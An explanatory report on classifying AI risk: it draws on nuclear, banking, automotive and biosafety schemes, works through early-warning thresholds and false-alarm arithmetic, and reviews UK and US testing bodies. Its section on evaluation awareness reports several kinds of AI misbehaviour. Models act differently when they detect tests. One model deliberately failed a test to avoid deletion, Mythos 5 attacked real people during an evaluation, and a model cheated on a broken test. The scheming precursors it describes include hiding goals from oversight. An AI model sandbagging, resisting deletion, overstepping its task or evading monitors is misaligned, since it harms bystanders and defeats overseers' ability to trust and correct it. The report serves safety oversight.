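The ratings themselves are harder to apply to AI. Carmakers can estimate exposure from decades of data on how people drive, and can test controllability with ordinary drivers on a track. Nobody has comparable data on how often a coding agent will have access to a live server while its user isn't watching. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. Other standards deal with attackers and with systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation, so a carmaker needs at least three standards for the kinds of hazard that a single AI scale would have to cover.

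### From a bank's balance sheet to its surcharge

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, designed a score for how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system. The score has five equally weighted categories of indicators. For most indicators, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiply the result by 10,000.

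Take an invented bank with total exposures (roughly, its loans, investments and commitments) of €1.9 trillion. If the total for the sample is €100 trillion, the bank's score for size is 1.9 ÷ 100 × 10,000 = 190. Suppose the other categories work out as follows:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Size | 190 |
| Links with other financial firms | 210 |
| Services that would be hard to replace, such as payments | 220 |
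| Complexity | 260 |
| Cross-border business | 300 |
| Average | 236 |

A bank with a score from 130 to 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The surcharge is 1.5% for scores from 230 to 329 and rises further in higher bands. At 1.5%, a bank with risk-weighted assets of €800 billion needs an extra €12 billion of shareholders' capital.

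If the bank cut its complexity score from 260 to 225, its average would fall to 229 and its surcharge to €8 billion. It could hold €4 billion less capital by shrinking one kind of business by about 13%. Because the figures traditionally came from the end of the year, the bank had an incentive to make this cut in December and reverse it in January. Researchers at central banks found signs of this behaviour, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. An AI developer that knew the date of a classification test could do something similar, for example by temporarily restricting an agent's tools.

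The score leaves out how likely the bank is to fail. A careful bank and a reckless one with the same figures get the same surcharge, and neither can lower its class by holding more capital. The class therefore stays stable when safeguards weaken, unlike the claims tool's class when it was based on residual risk.

A relative score also doesn't show when risk rises across the whole sample. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change, even though any failure would probably do more harm. The EU's test for high-impact capabilities has the same weakness in principle because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, but its fixed compute threshold partly makes up for this.

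Even a correct risk class does not guarantee sufficient safeguards. Supervisors had correctly listed Credit Suisse as a globally important bank whose failure could endanger the financial system, and it met its capital requirements at the end of 2022. But customers withdrew their money so quickly that the Swiss government had to arrange its sale to UBS the following March. The capital surcharge that came with the bank's classification was a safeguard against losses rather than a run.

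### A proposed US hazard scale for AI

On 17 November 2026, US Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, published *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which proposes building an AI scale on two of these models. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the framework a plan. The framework does not name a bill and has no legal force.

According to the framework, there is no common way to identify when an AI model becomes dangerous and there are no agreed safeguards for each level of risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would jointly set the levels and their safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and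 publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would check whether the safeguards match each model's risk.

Publishing the rules for classifying AI systems would be a change from current practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the US government had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Unless the rules are published, a company's customers, competitors and critics cannot check a classification against them.

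Kelly's framework describes nuclear categories as if each came with its own required safeguards, which is more accurate for biosafety levels. For an AI scale, a fixed package of safeguards is easy to inspect, but it may suit neither a coding agent nor a biology model well. Requiring an analysis of each model would fit better, but it depends on how honest and thorough the analysis is. The agencies could combine the two by requiring a minimum package at each level and further analysis at the higher ones.

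The plan also leaves open who would assign a model to a level and whether the model's refusals would count as a safeguard. In most of the older schemes, the government or a standards body writes the rules and the company applies them. Under the same arrangement, an AI company would still judge which level its model belongs in, but with less freedom than it has now and with examiners on site.

Six months is probably enough to develop a first scale for cyberattacks, since companies already test for these abilities and agencies can compare the levels with real incidents. That looks short for a loss-of-control scale. Commenting in June on another plan for federal AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, said that metrics for loss of control did not yet exist and that the plan compressed several years of work into single sentences. Incidents are also least useful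 for checking the most severe levels, because if no AI system has yet contributed to a mass-casualty attack, agencies can check those levels only against scenarios and near misses.

### Where physical hazards are a poor model

Two inspectors with good equipment will agree on the weight of a stock of plutonium, but a test of an AI model's abilities shows only the minimum it can do, and the model may behave differently if it detects the test.

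The contrast is only partial, because a nuclear category depends on estimates as well as weight. These cover how much of the material would escape, how much of it people would breathe in, and what it would do to their lungs. The agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme later changed the assumptions used in 1992 and raised the Category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 from 8.4 to 38.6 grams. A laboratory with 20 grams was therefore in Category 3 under the old method and below it under the new one. The staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board concluded that the agency's approach was not technically justified. At the time of that review, the Department of Energy allowed its contractors to use three different methods.

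A bigger difference is that a model's abilities can grow after someone has classified it. The amount of plutonium in a building grows only if someone brings more in, so a contractor can choose a category in advance and enforce its limit at the door. A developer can't set a similar limit on what a model learns, and better tools can raise its abilities again after release, as they did for the coding agent. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A class assigned just before release would therefore come too late for those risks and wouldn't account for abilities gained afterward.

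Pathogens are closer to AI in this respect, because their traits are only fairly stable. In experiments published in 2012, researchers altered H5N1 bird flu and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) added stricter containment rules for such strains. Biosafety committees can handle such changes because researchers usually plan the experiment and can ask for approval first. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to reclassify a model before giving it new tools or further training. That could work for a company that controls its own model, but not for thousands of people who each download a copy and modify it.

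The nuclear analogy is weakest when it comes to copying. If a thief takes a kilogram of plutonium, its owner will discover the loss at the next inventory. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leaves the originals in place, and the copy works just as well. Viruses also multiply, but health officials can isolate patients and trace their contacts, and an outbreak can end. There is no comparable way to recall weights stored on private computers around the world. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in Britain's rules.

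The safeguards at a nuclear facility or a laboratory are part of the site. An AI company's content filters and monitoring also stay behind when someone takes the model's weights. The hazard level of a model that others can download or could easily steal should therefore be set as if those safeguards were absent. This is stricter than the nuclear rule, which counts some sealed containers as safeguards.

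The older schemes also rarely classify an object without its setting. A gram of plutonium gets a category only when it is in a facility with other material, and a steering motor gets a safety level only when engineers know which faults could occur on which roads. Kelly's plan would instead assign levels to models. It would follow its own examples more closely if it assigned levels to a model together with its tools, users and the security around it.

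### Whether classes can come before good measurement

Supporters of an AI scale can reply that other industries also classified risks before they could measure them perfectly, and genetic engineering is the best example. In 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss moving genes between organisms, nobody knew how dangerous the work was. The scientists sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group with a degree of containment. The next year, NIH turned this approach into guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and a ban on some experiments.

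Researchers then tested whether the fears were justified, working under the strictest containment. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and kept relaxing them as more evidence came in. The early classes were wrong about many experiments, but they let the work continue while researchers learned more about the risks.

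The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. According to Leveson and Turner (1993), the manufacturer's safety analysis had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The company had also replaced hardware safeguards from an earlier model with software. Under IEC 62304, a later standard for medical software, manufacturers avoid such guesses by assuming that the software will fail and classifying it by the worst injury the failure could cause. Risk classes can therefore be most useful when a probability is impossible to measure, provided that people don't invent one.

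Classifying products by the worst harm they could cause carries over to AI only in part. Manufacturers can tell a dangerous infusion pump from a harmless one this way because the injury a pump can cause is limited. The harm from a general-purpose model may have no clear limit, and assuming the worst would put nearly every capable model in the top class.

The rest of the history supports the reply less well. Most of these schemes did begin with imperfect measurements, but their designers already knew a lot about how people got hurt. The present nuclear categories date from 1992, about half a century after the United States began producing plutonium. ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, decades after carmakers first used electronics to control engines and brakes. The bank scores followed a global crisis. Biosafety levels also came after long experience of accidents. In 1951 the microbiologists Edward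 Sulkin and Robert Pike published a survey of American laboratories that counted 1,342 infections, only a third of which had appeared in the scientific literature.

Some risk scales have failed. In 2002 the US government introduced five colour-coded levels for the threat of terrorism. Officials never used the lowest two, the public had little idea what to do differently at each level, and the government abolished the scale in 2011. The colours were not tied to a published measurement or to clear safeguards.

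The history therefore supports an early AI scale only under certain conditions. The gene-splicing rules began strict, and researchers had to produce evidence before NIH relaxed them. The rules also applied to a small field that depended heavily on public money, and many scientists had already agreed to pause the riskiest experiments. AI developers are richer, compete much harder and have products on the market. If an AI scale started lenient and the agencies tightened it only after evidence emerged, they would be asking companies to withdraw products that people already use, which would be too late for models with downloadable weights.

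A risk scale also needs rules for how it can be revised. When the Department of Energy updated its nuclear safety regulation in 2020, it dropped a plan that would have let it replace the categorisation standard with a "successor document". According to Exchange Monitor, the safety board had complained that such a document might not have to go through the federal rulemaking process. Requiring that process protects a scale from being quietly weakened, but the process can take years, and AI abilities change within months. One compromise would be to let agencies raise a model's level quickly but require the full process to lower it.

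## Choosing the signs that trigger a warning

Anyone who wants to move a model to a higher class in time has to decide beforehand which test result counts as a warning. If the sign appears too late, there is no time left to build safeguards, and if nearly every model shows it, it can't be used to identify which models to worry about.

### How far below the capability threshold

The gap between an early-warning threshold and the capability threshold above it has to cover the time for judging a result and building safeguards, as in the earlier lead-time example. It also has to cover the interval between tests, because a model may pass the lower threshold the day after one test and the developer won't notice until the next. In the worst case:

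notice needed = interval between tests + time to judge + time to build safeguards.

A developer can use the speed of progress to convert these months into a level of ability. Suppose it measures the coding agent's hacking ability by the longest practice task the agent can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The capability threshold is 40 hours, and the agent's limit doubles every four months. The developer tests every three months, experts take one month to judge a result, and the safeguards take four months to build. The developer therefore needs eight months' notice, enough time for the limit to double twice, so the early-warning threshold should be 40 ÷ 2² = 10 hours.

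On 1 January the agent scores just under the early-warning threshold of 10 hours, so there is no warning. On 1 April it scores about 17 hours, which triggers one. The experts agree by 1 May, and the safeguards are ready on 1 September, just as the agent reaches 40 hours. If the developer had set the threshold at 20 hours, an agent that scored just under it on 1 January would have reached 40 hours around 1 May, four months before the safeguards were ready.

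| What changes | Notice needed | Early-warning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 10 hours |
| The developer tests every month | 6 months | About 14 hours |
| Safeguards take eight months to build | 12 months | 5 hours |
| The agent's limit doubles every two months | 8 months | 2.5 hours |

The speed of progress has a large effect and is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the pace is rising. Estimates of efficiency gains vary even more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which is a factor of about 2 to 15 over eight months. A developer who used training compute as the warning sign would therefore not know whether to set the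 threshold at half the dangerous amount or at a fifteenth.

The calculation also assumes steady progress, but one large training run can deliver a year's gains between two scheduled tests. This is a good reason to test after a set increase in effective compute as well as after a set number of months.

Frequent testing costs money, but the first tests can be cheap. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts with low-cost preliminary evaluations and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" below the hazard thresholds.

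### Precursory capabilities

A developer cannot tell from a score in hours what the agent has learned to do. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose watching instead for precursory capabilities, the simpler skills that a dangerous action requires. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them.

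Pistillo and Stix base their approach on event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. They arrange an AI system's skills in causal order and group them into zones that lead to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the early zones, the system can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it. Further along, it can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if others discover them. Close to the red line, it can hide its goals even under strong oversight.

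The same method could be applied to the coding agent's ability to break into networks. The zones and responses below are invented.

| Zone | What the agent can do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand code and how computers exchange data | Routine tests |
| 2 | Recognise a known type of security flaw in a practice program | More frequent tests |
| 3 | Exploit such a flaw in an unprotected practice system | Start building safeguards; alert a specialist body |
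| 4 | Carry out a many-step attack on a protected practice network, with some human help | Finish the safeguards; restrict access |
| Red line | Carry out whole attacks on well-protected systems without help | No release unless the safeguards work |

Company frameworks already list some early signs, but Pistillo and Stix note that these are levels of ability and do not necessarily depend on one another. They also want all developers to use the same list. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of this work, suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start by reaching a preliminary consensus. A common list would make it harder for a company to leave out a sign that its own model already shows.

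Necessary skills are better for ruling danger out than for detecting it. If an agent really cannot recognise a security flaw, it can't find and exploit one by itself. But almost every leading model understands code, so an alarm in Zone 1 would go off constantly. Signs in Zone 4 are much more informative but leave much less time to respond.

It is also easy to misjudge which skills are necessary, because an agent that lacks one may have a tool or a human accomplice that supplies it. Pistillo and Stix present their scheming list as an illustration, not a complete description. Developers could check such a list against past test results. Even one model that passed a later test while truly lacking an earlier skill would disprove that part of the order.

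### Alert thresholds and yellow lines

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April 2026 and was still the newest edition in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). The framework sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each critical capability level, to catch a model that could reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up so much that this buffer is no longer adequate, the company may test more often or move the threshold.

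When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans would centre on safeguards, but if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may consist of updating the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was too low, but it also lets the company respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

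"Marginally earlier" may not be early enough either. In the example above, the coding agent's developer needed a threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level. Google can safely set its threshold closer to the dangerous level only if it tests frequently and its safeguards are nearly ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro has already reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

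Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers models with enough situational awareness, and enough ability to get around basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Tracked levels mark smaller harms, unlike alert thresholds, which mark an earlier point on the way to severe harm. A model will often reach the tracked level first, so that level may also serve as a warning.

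The best-known Chinese scheme with coloured lines is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its yellow lines are early-warning indicators and its red lines are thresholds for intolerable risk.

| Marker | What it indicates | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google's alert threshold | A critical level may be near | Assessment and a response plan |
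| Google's tracked level | Possible significant harm | Proportionate safeguards and a review of residual risk |
| Google's critical level | Possible severe harm | Stronger security; a reviewed safety argument before general release |
| Yellow line | Early warning | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red line | Intolerable risk | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

Crossing a yellow line leads directly to restrictions, while crossing Google's alert threshold leads to a decision about how to respond. The Chinese approach leaves less room for delay, but a badly placed yellow line would have worse consequences. When the Chinese laboratory applied its scheme in 2025, it found no model past a red line but put most in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, so that warning is little help in deciding which model to examine first.

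The World Internet Conference's more recent report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by an international group under Chinese leadership, matches the response to the kind of harm. It recommends rapid containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring for those that build up slowly. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for capability thresholds set in advance, tests before deployment, and a way to shut the system down or return to an earlier version.

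### False alarms and missed warnings

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the 980 harmless ones. It raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 18 of 116 alarms are true. The second column shows the results if the test catches only half of the dangerous models.

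| | Catches 90% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | 98 |
| All alarms | 116 | 108 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15.5% | 9.3% |
| Dangerous models that pass | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Five times as many dangerous models pass in the second column, yet the total number of alarms falls by only 7%. A developer who watched the alarm rate would probably not notice that the test had become weaker. A pass is also much less reassuring, because passing the weaker test only lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to 1.1%.

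Anthropic met both problems when it searched for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 test records found three incidents. It missed a set of records containing a fourth, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

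Most of those 9.2 million flags led to nothing serious, which was acceptable because an AI model could check each one with little effort. Anthropic could therefore make the first stage very sensitive. The same rate of useless alarms would be intolerable if each one delayed a product by a month.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this trade-off. Let *p* be the probability of harm if nobody acts, *H* the size of that harm, *L* the part of it that acting would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. Without action, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With action, it is *C* + *p* × (*H* − *L*). Acting is better when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

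*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that delaying the coding agent costs €5 million, and that a dangerous model would certainly cause a loss of €100 million, which the delay would avert. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. That probability is 15.5% after an alarm from the better test and 9.3% after an alarm from the weaker one, so the developer should delay in either case, even though most of these alarms are false.

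If the avertable loss rises to €1 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.5%. A model that passes the better test can go ahead, since its probability of being dangerous is about 0.2%. A model that passes the weaker test should wait, because its probability of 1.1% is above the break-even point. A model that fails the weaker test should wait too, so that test no longer affects the decision and there is little reason to run it.

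The break-even probability is higher for someone who bears only part of the loss. If the developer would pay €20 million of the €100 million, its break-even probability is 25%, so it would release the agent despite an alarm from the better test. This is an argument for letting someone other than the developer decide when to act.

Less burdensome responses are worthwhile at lower probabilities. Asking a specialist body to take a second look is far less burdensome than delaying a release, so the threshold for telling someone can be lower than the threshold for a delay. False alarms do further harm, though, because people who receive too many may ignore a true one. The rule also depends on accurate estimates, and nobody has a reliable value for *L* when the harm is a permanent loss of control over AI.

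### The noise-to-signal ratio

Economists who try to predict financial crises compare warning signs by their noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate. For the two tests above, it is 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11 and 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20. A lower ratio is better, and a sign with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is just as likely to appear before a quiet period as before a crisis.

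The ratio also shows how much an alarm should change someone's estimate of the danger. Dividing the odds of danger before the test by the ratio gives the odds after an alarm. In the example, the odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. For the better test, dividing by the ratio multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 49, or 18 true alarms to 98 false ones. For the weaker test, it multiplies them by only five.

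In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart applied this method to data from 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. They counted a signal as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months, and for each indicator they chose the threshold with the lowest ratio. The best indicator was an unusually strong real exchange rate, with a ratio of about 0.19. Some others, including imports, had ratios above 1.

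The noise-to-signal method did less well on new crises. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) asked how much three existing models would have helped someone in late 1996 foresee the 1997 Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts. The third, which used the noise-to-signal method, was somewhat informative but not reliable.

A test can also have a low ratio and still miss most dangerous models. One that catches 9% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has the same ratio of 0.11 as the better test above, but it misses about 18 of the 20 dangerous models. For this reason, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, looked for the lowest ratio among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of banking crises. They found that the best sign of a coming crisis was a ratio of credit to GDP well above its long-term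 trend. International bank rules use the gap between this ratio and its trend as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital.

AI developers can borrow the requirement for a minimum detection rate, but they can't yet calculate trustworthy ratios for the worst harms because they don't have dozens of cases to learn from, as the economists did with crises. Calculating ratios for AI is most realistic for smaller, more frequent events, such as agents exceeding their permissions.

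### When models recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a dangerous model has the same chance of setting off the alarm every time. This is doubtful if the model can tell it is being tested. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), UK AISI found that in 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

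A model can consider that it might be being tested without behaving differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring the change in behaviour. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the company published little about how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can work out how far to lower the estimate of the test's detection rate.

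Experiments with other models suggest that the effect can make them look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Tests of ability can mislead in the same way. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out the correct answers but deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

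Reading what a model writes does not reliably reveal whether it has recognised a test. In UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS also cites, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

Even experts with good access can disagree about why a model's behavior improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they noticed they were being tested.

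A failed test should count for more than a passed one, because bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

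Tests can also exaggerate what a model can do. A model may get a high score through a shortcut without having the ability the test was meant to measure, which produces a false alarm. UK AISI built a monitor to find such cheating and warns that the monitor may miss some cases. A setup mistake made one cyber test impossible to solve, and a model cheated on it so persistently that it set off a security alert at the institute. The cheating was a separate warning sign, although the test did not show whether the model could have solved the intended task.

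### Making warnings more reliable

One response to these problems is to use several signs at once. Suppose two tests each catch half of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. If an alarm from either test is enough, and the tests fail for unrelated reasons, together they catch 15 of the 20, but false alarms rise from 98 to about 186. If the same ten dangerous models recognise both tests and behave well in them, however, the second test catches no additional dangerous models. Even ten tests may therefore catch few more dangerous models than one if they share a weakness.

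The signs therefore need to come from different kinds of evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on the model's result on one such task, a questionnaire, and an interview with researchers at Anthropic. A model cannot spoil an interview with its developers by recognising a test, but the interview and the questionnaire both depend on what Anthropic chose to share. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could otherwise appear harmless. UK AISI acknowledges that it tests only a limited number of scenarios and wants a broader set of evaluations.

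Monitoring after release avoids part of the problem because the model is doing real work. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review when an agent makes a mistake or attempts something unauthorised. But by then the dangerous ability is already in use, and a developer cannot monitor copies that people run on their own computers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

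Wider margins help when the tests are in doubt. If the coding agent's developer suspects that its tests show only half of the agent's true limit, a measured limit of 10 hours may mean a true limit of 20, and the early-warning threshold should fall from 10 hours to 5. Barnett argues more broadly for caution because it may be impossible to recognise the point after which governments can no longer restrain AI development. Lower thresholds mean more false alarms, so the first response should be something practical to do often, such as running further tests or starting work on a safeguard early.

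## The specialist bodies that test models and issue warnings

A developer that finds a warning sign in its own model can often decide whether to tell anyone. Several governments have therefore set up specialist bodies whose own technical staff can look for such signs without relying entirely on developers. The British and American bodies test models that developers agree to share. Authorities in the EU and China can demand information and, in some circumstances, have a model taken off the market.

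### Britain's taskforce and institute

In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with initial funding of £100 million. It became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recruited AI researchers into a government that had hardly any. In November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025.

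*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality. It added that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a company may notice that its model gives detailed answers about nerve agents, but it cannot check them against secret weapons research.

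UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Leading companies let it test models before release. By December 2025 its research covered more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference. The institute reported that month that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system where it had tried, although the newest safeguards took its experts much longer to defeat.

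Developers have good reason to repair a weakness like that, since criminals might find it too. But the institute has no legal right to see a model and cannot delay its release. If it finds a danger, it can tell the developer, advise ministers and security agencies, and publish its results. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes the Labour Party's promise of "binding regulation" of the leading developers before it won the 2024 election. Labour has not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by October.

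The institute's own work can also cause harm, as it did in July 2026 when a model under evaluation tried to attack real people. The AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the institute had deliberately given its test environment internet access. After detecting the incident, the institute stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time and isolating models more strongly.

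The minister also said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. That is awkward for the institute, because helping developers improve their security is part of its job. It also affects the debate about giving the institute more access, because if a law entitled it to test the most dangerous models, it would need containment at least as good as the developers'.

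The government is also spending more on response. It has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a team that will handle incidents involving AI agents. Narayan said in September that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

### The gaps a parliamentary committee found

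In October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry by hearing evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last.

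The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. It praised AISI's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's. The committee listed ten gaps, which fall roughly into four groups:

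| Problem | Gaps in Britain's rules |
|---|---|
| Deciding what is too dangerous | No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds |
| Finding out | No statutory access to models; no independent verification of safety claims; no required safety evidence before release; no mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Acting in time | Weak controls on training, containment and internal use; no power to restrict or halt deployment; weak safeguards for irreversible release |
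| Dealing with harm afterwards | Inadequate liability and redress |

Suppose the coding agent's developer gives AISI a week to test the agent before release. AISI concludes that the agent can break into well-protected systems, but the developer's own team disagrees. Under present law, the developer's view prevails. A right of access would give AISI more time to test, but the developer could still ignore the result. A power to stop the release would be hard to use fairly without the first item in the table, because nobody would have defined an unacceptable level of danger in advance.

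The best argument against new powers is that companies cooperate partly because AISI cannot punish them. If a bad result could lead to a ban, they might share as little as the law allowed. The committee itself credits voluntary cooperation with making AISI's work possible. Aviation reduces this problem by separating the people who investigate accidents from the agency that can ground aircraft. Britain could likewise leave testing to AISI and give another authority the power to act on the results. Companies would probably still be less open, knowing that the results could reach that authority, but they would no longer make the final decision.

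Even a strong British law would have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could stop a company from offering a model to British customers, but it could not easily stop a training run in California. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, and is collecting evidence on how Britain could pursue one during its G20 presidency in 2027. The government has not committed to new powers, but Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair in September that it was keeping the full range of possible interventions under consideration.

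### The US centre and the TRAINS taskforce

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it in NIST, the federal standards agency. For 2024, Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million, a fraction of AISI's budget. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models as well as American ones.

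CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and it has no power to restrict a model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models CAISI tested to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. The warning could help a company choose a supplier, but it could not remove the models from use, and anyone could already download their weights.

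A standards agency does not have all the expertise such tests need. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. The first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health, and included ten national laboratories. They were to develop tests and assess risks together. Scientists at a nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is right. TRAINS lets government agencies share staff and knowledge, but it has no authority of its own over developers.

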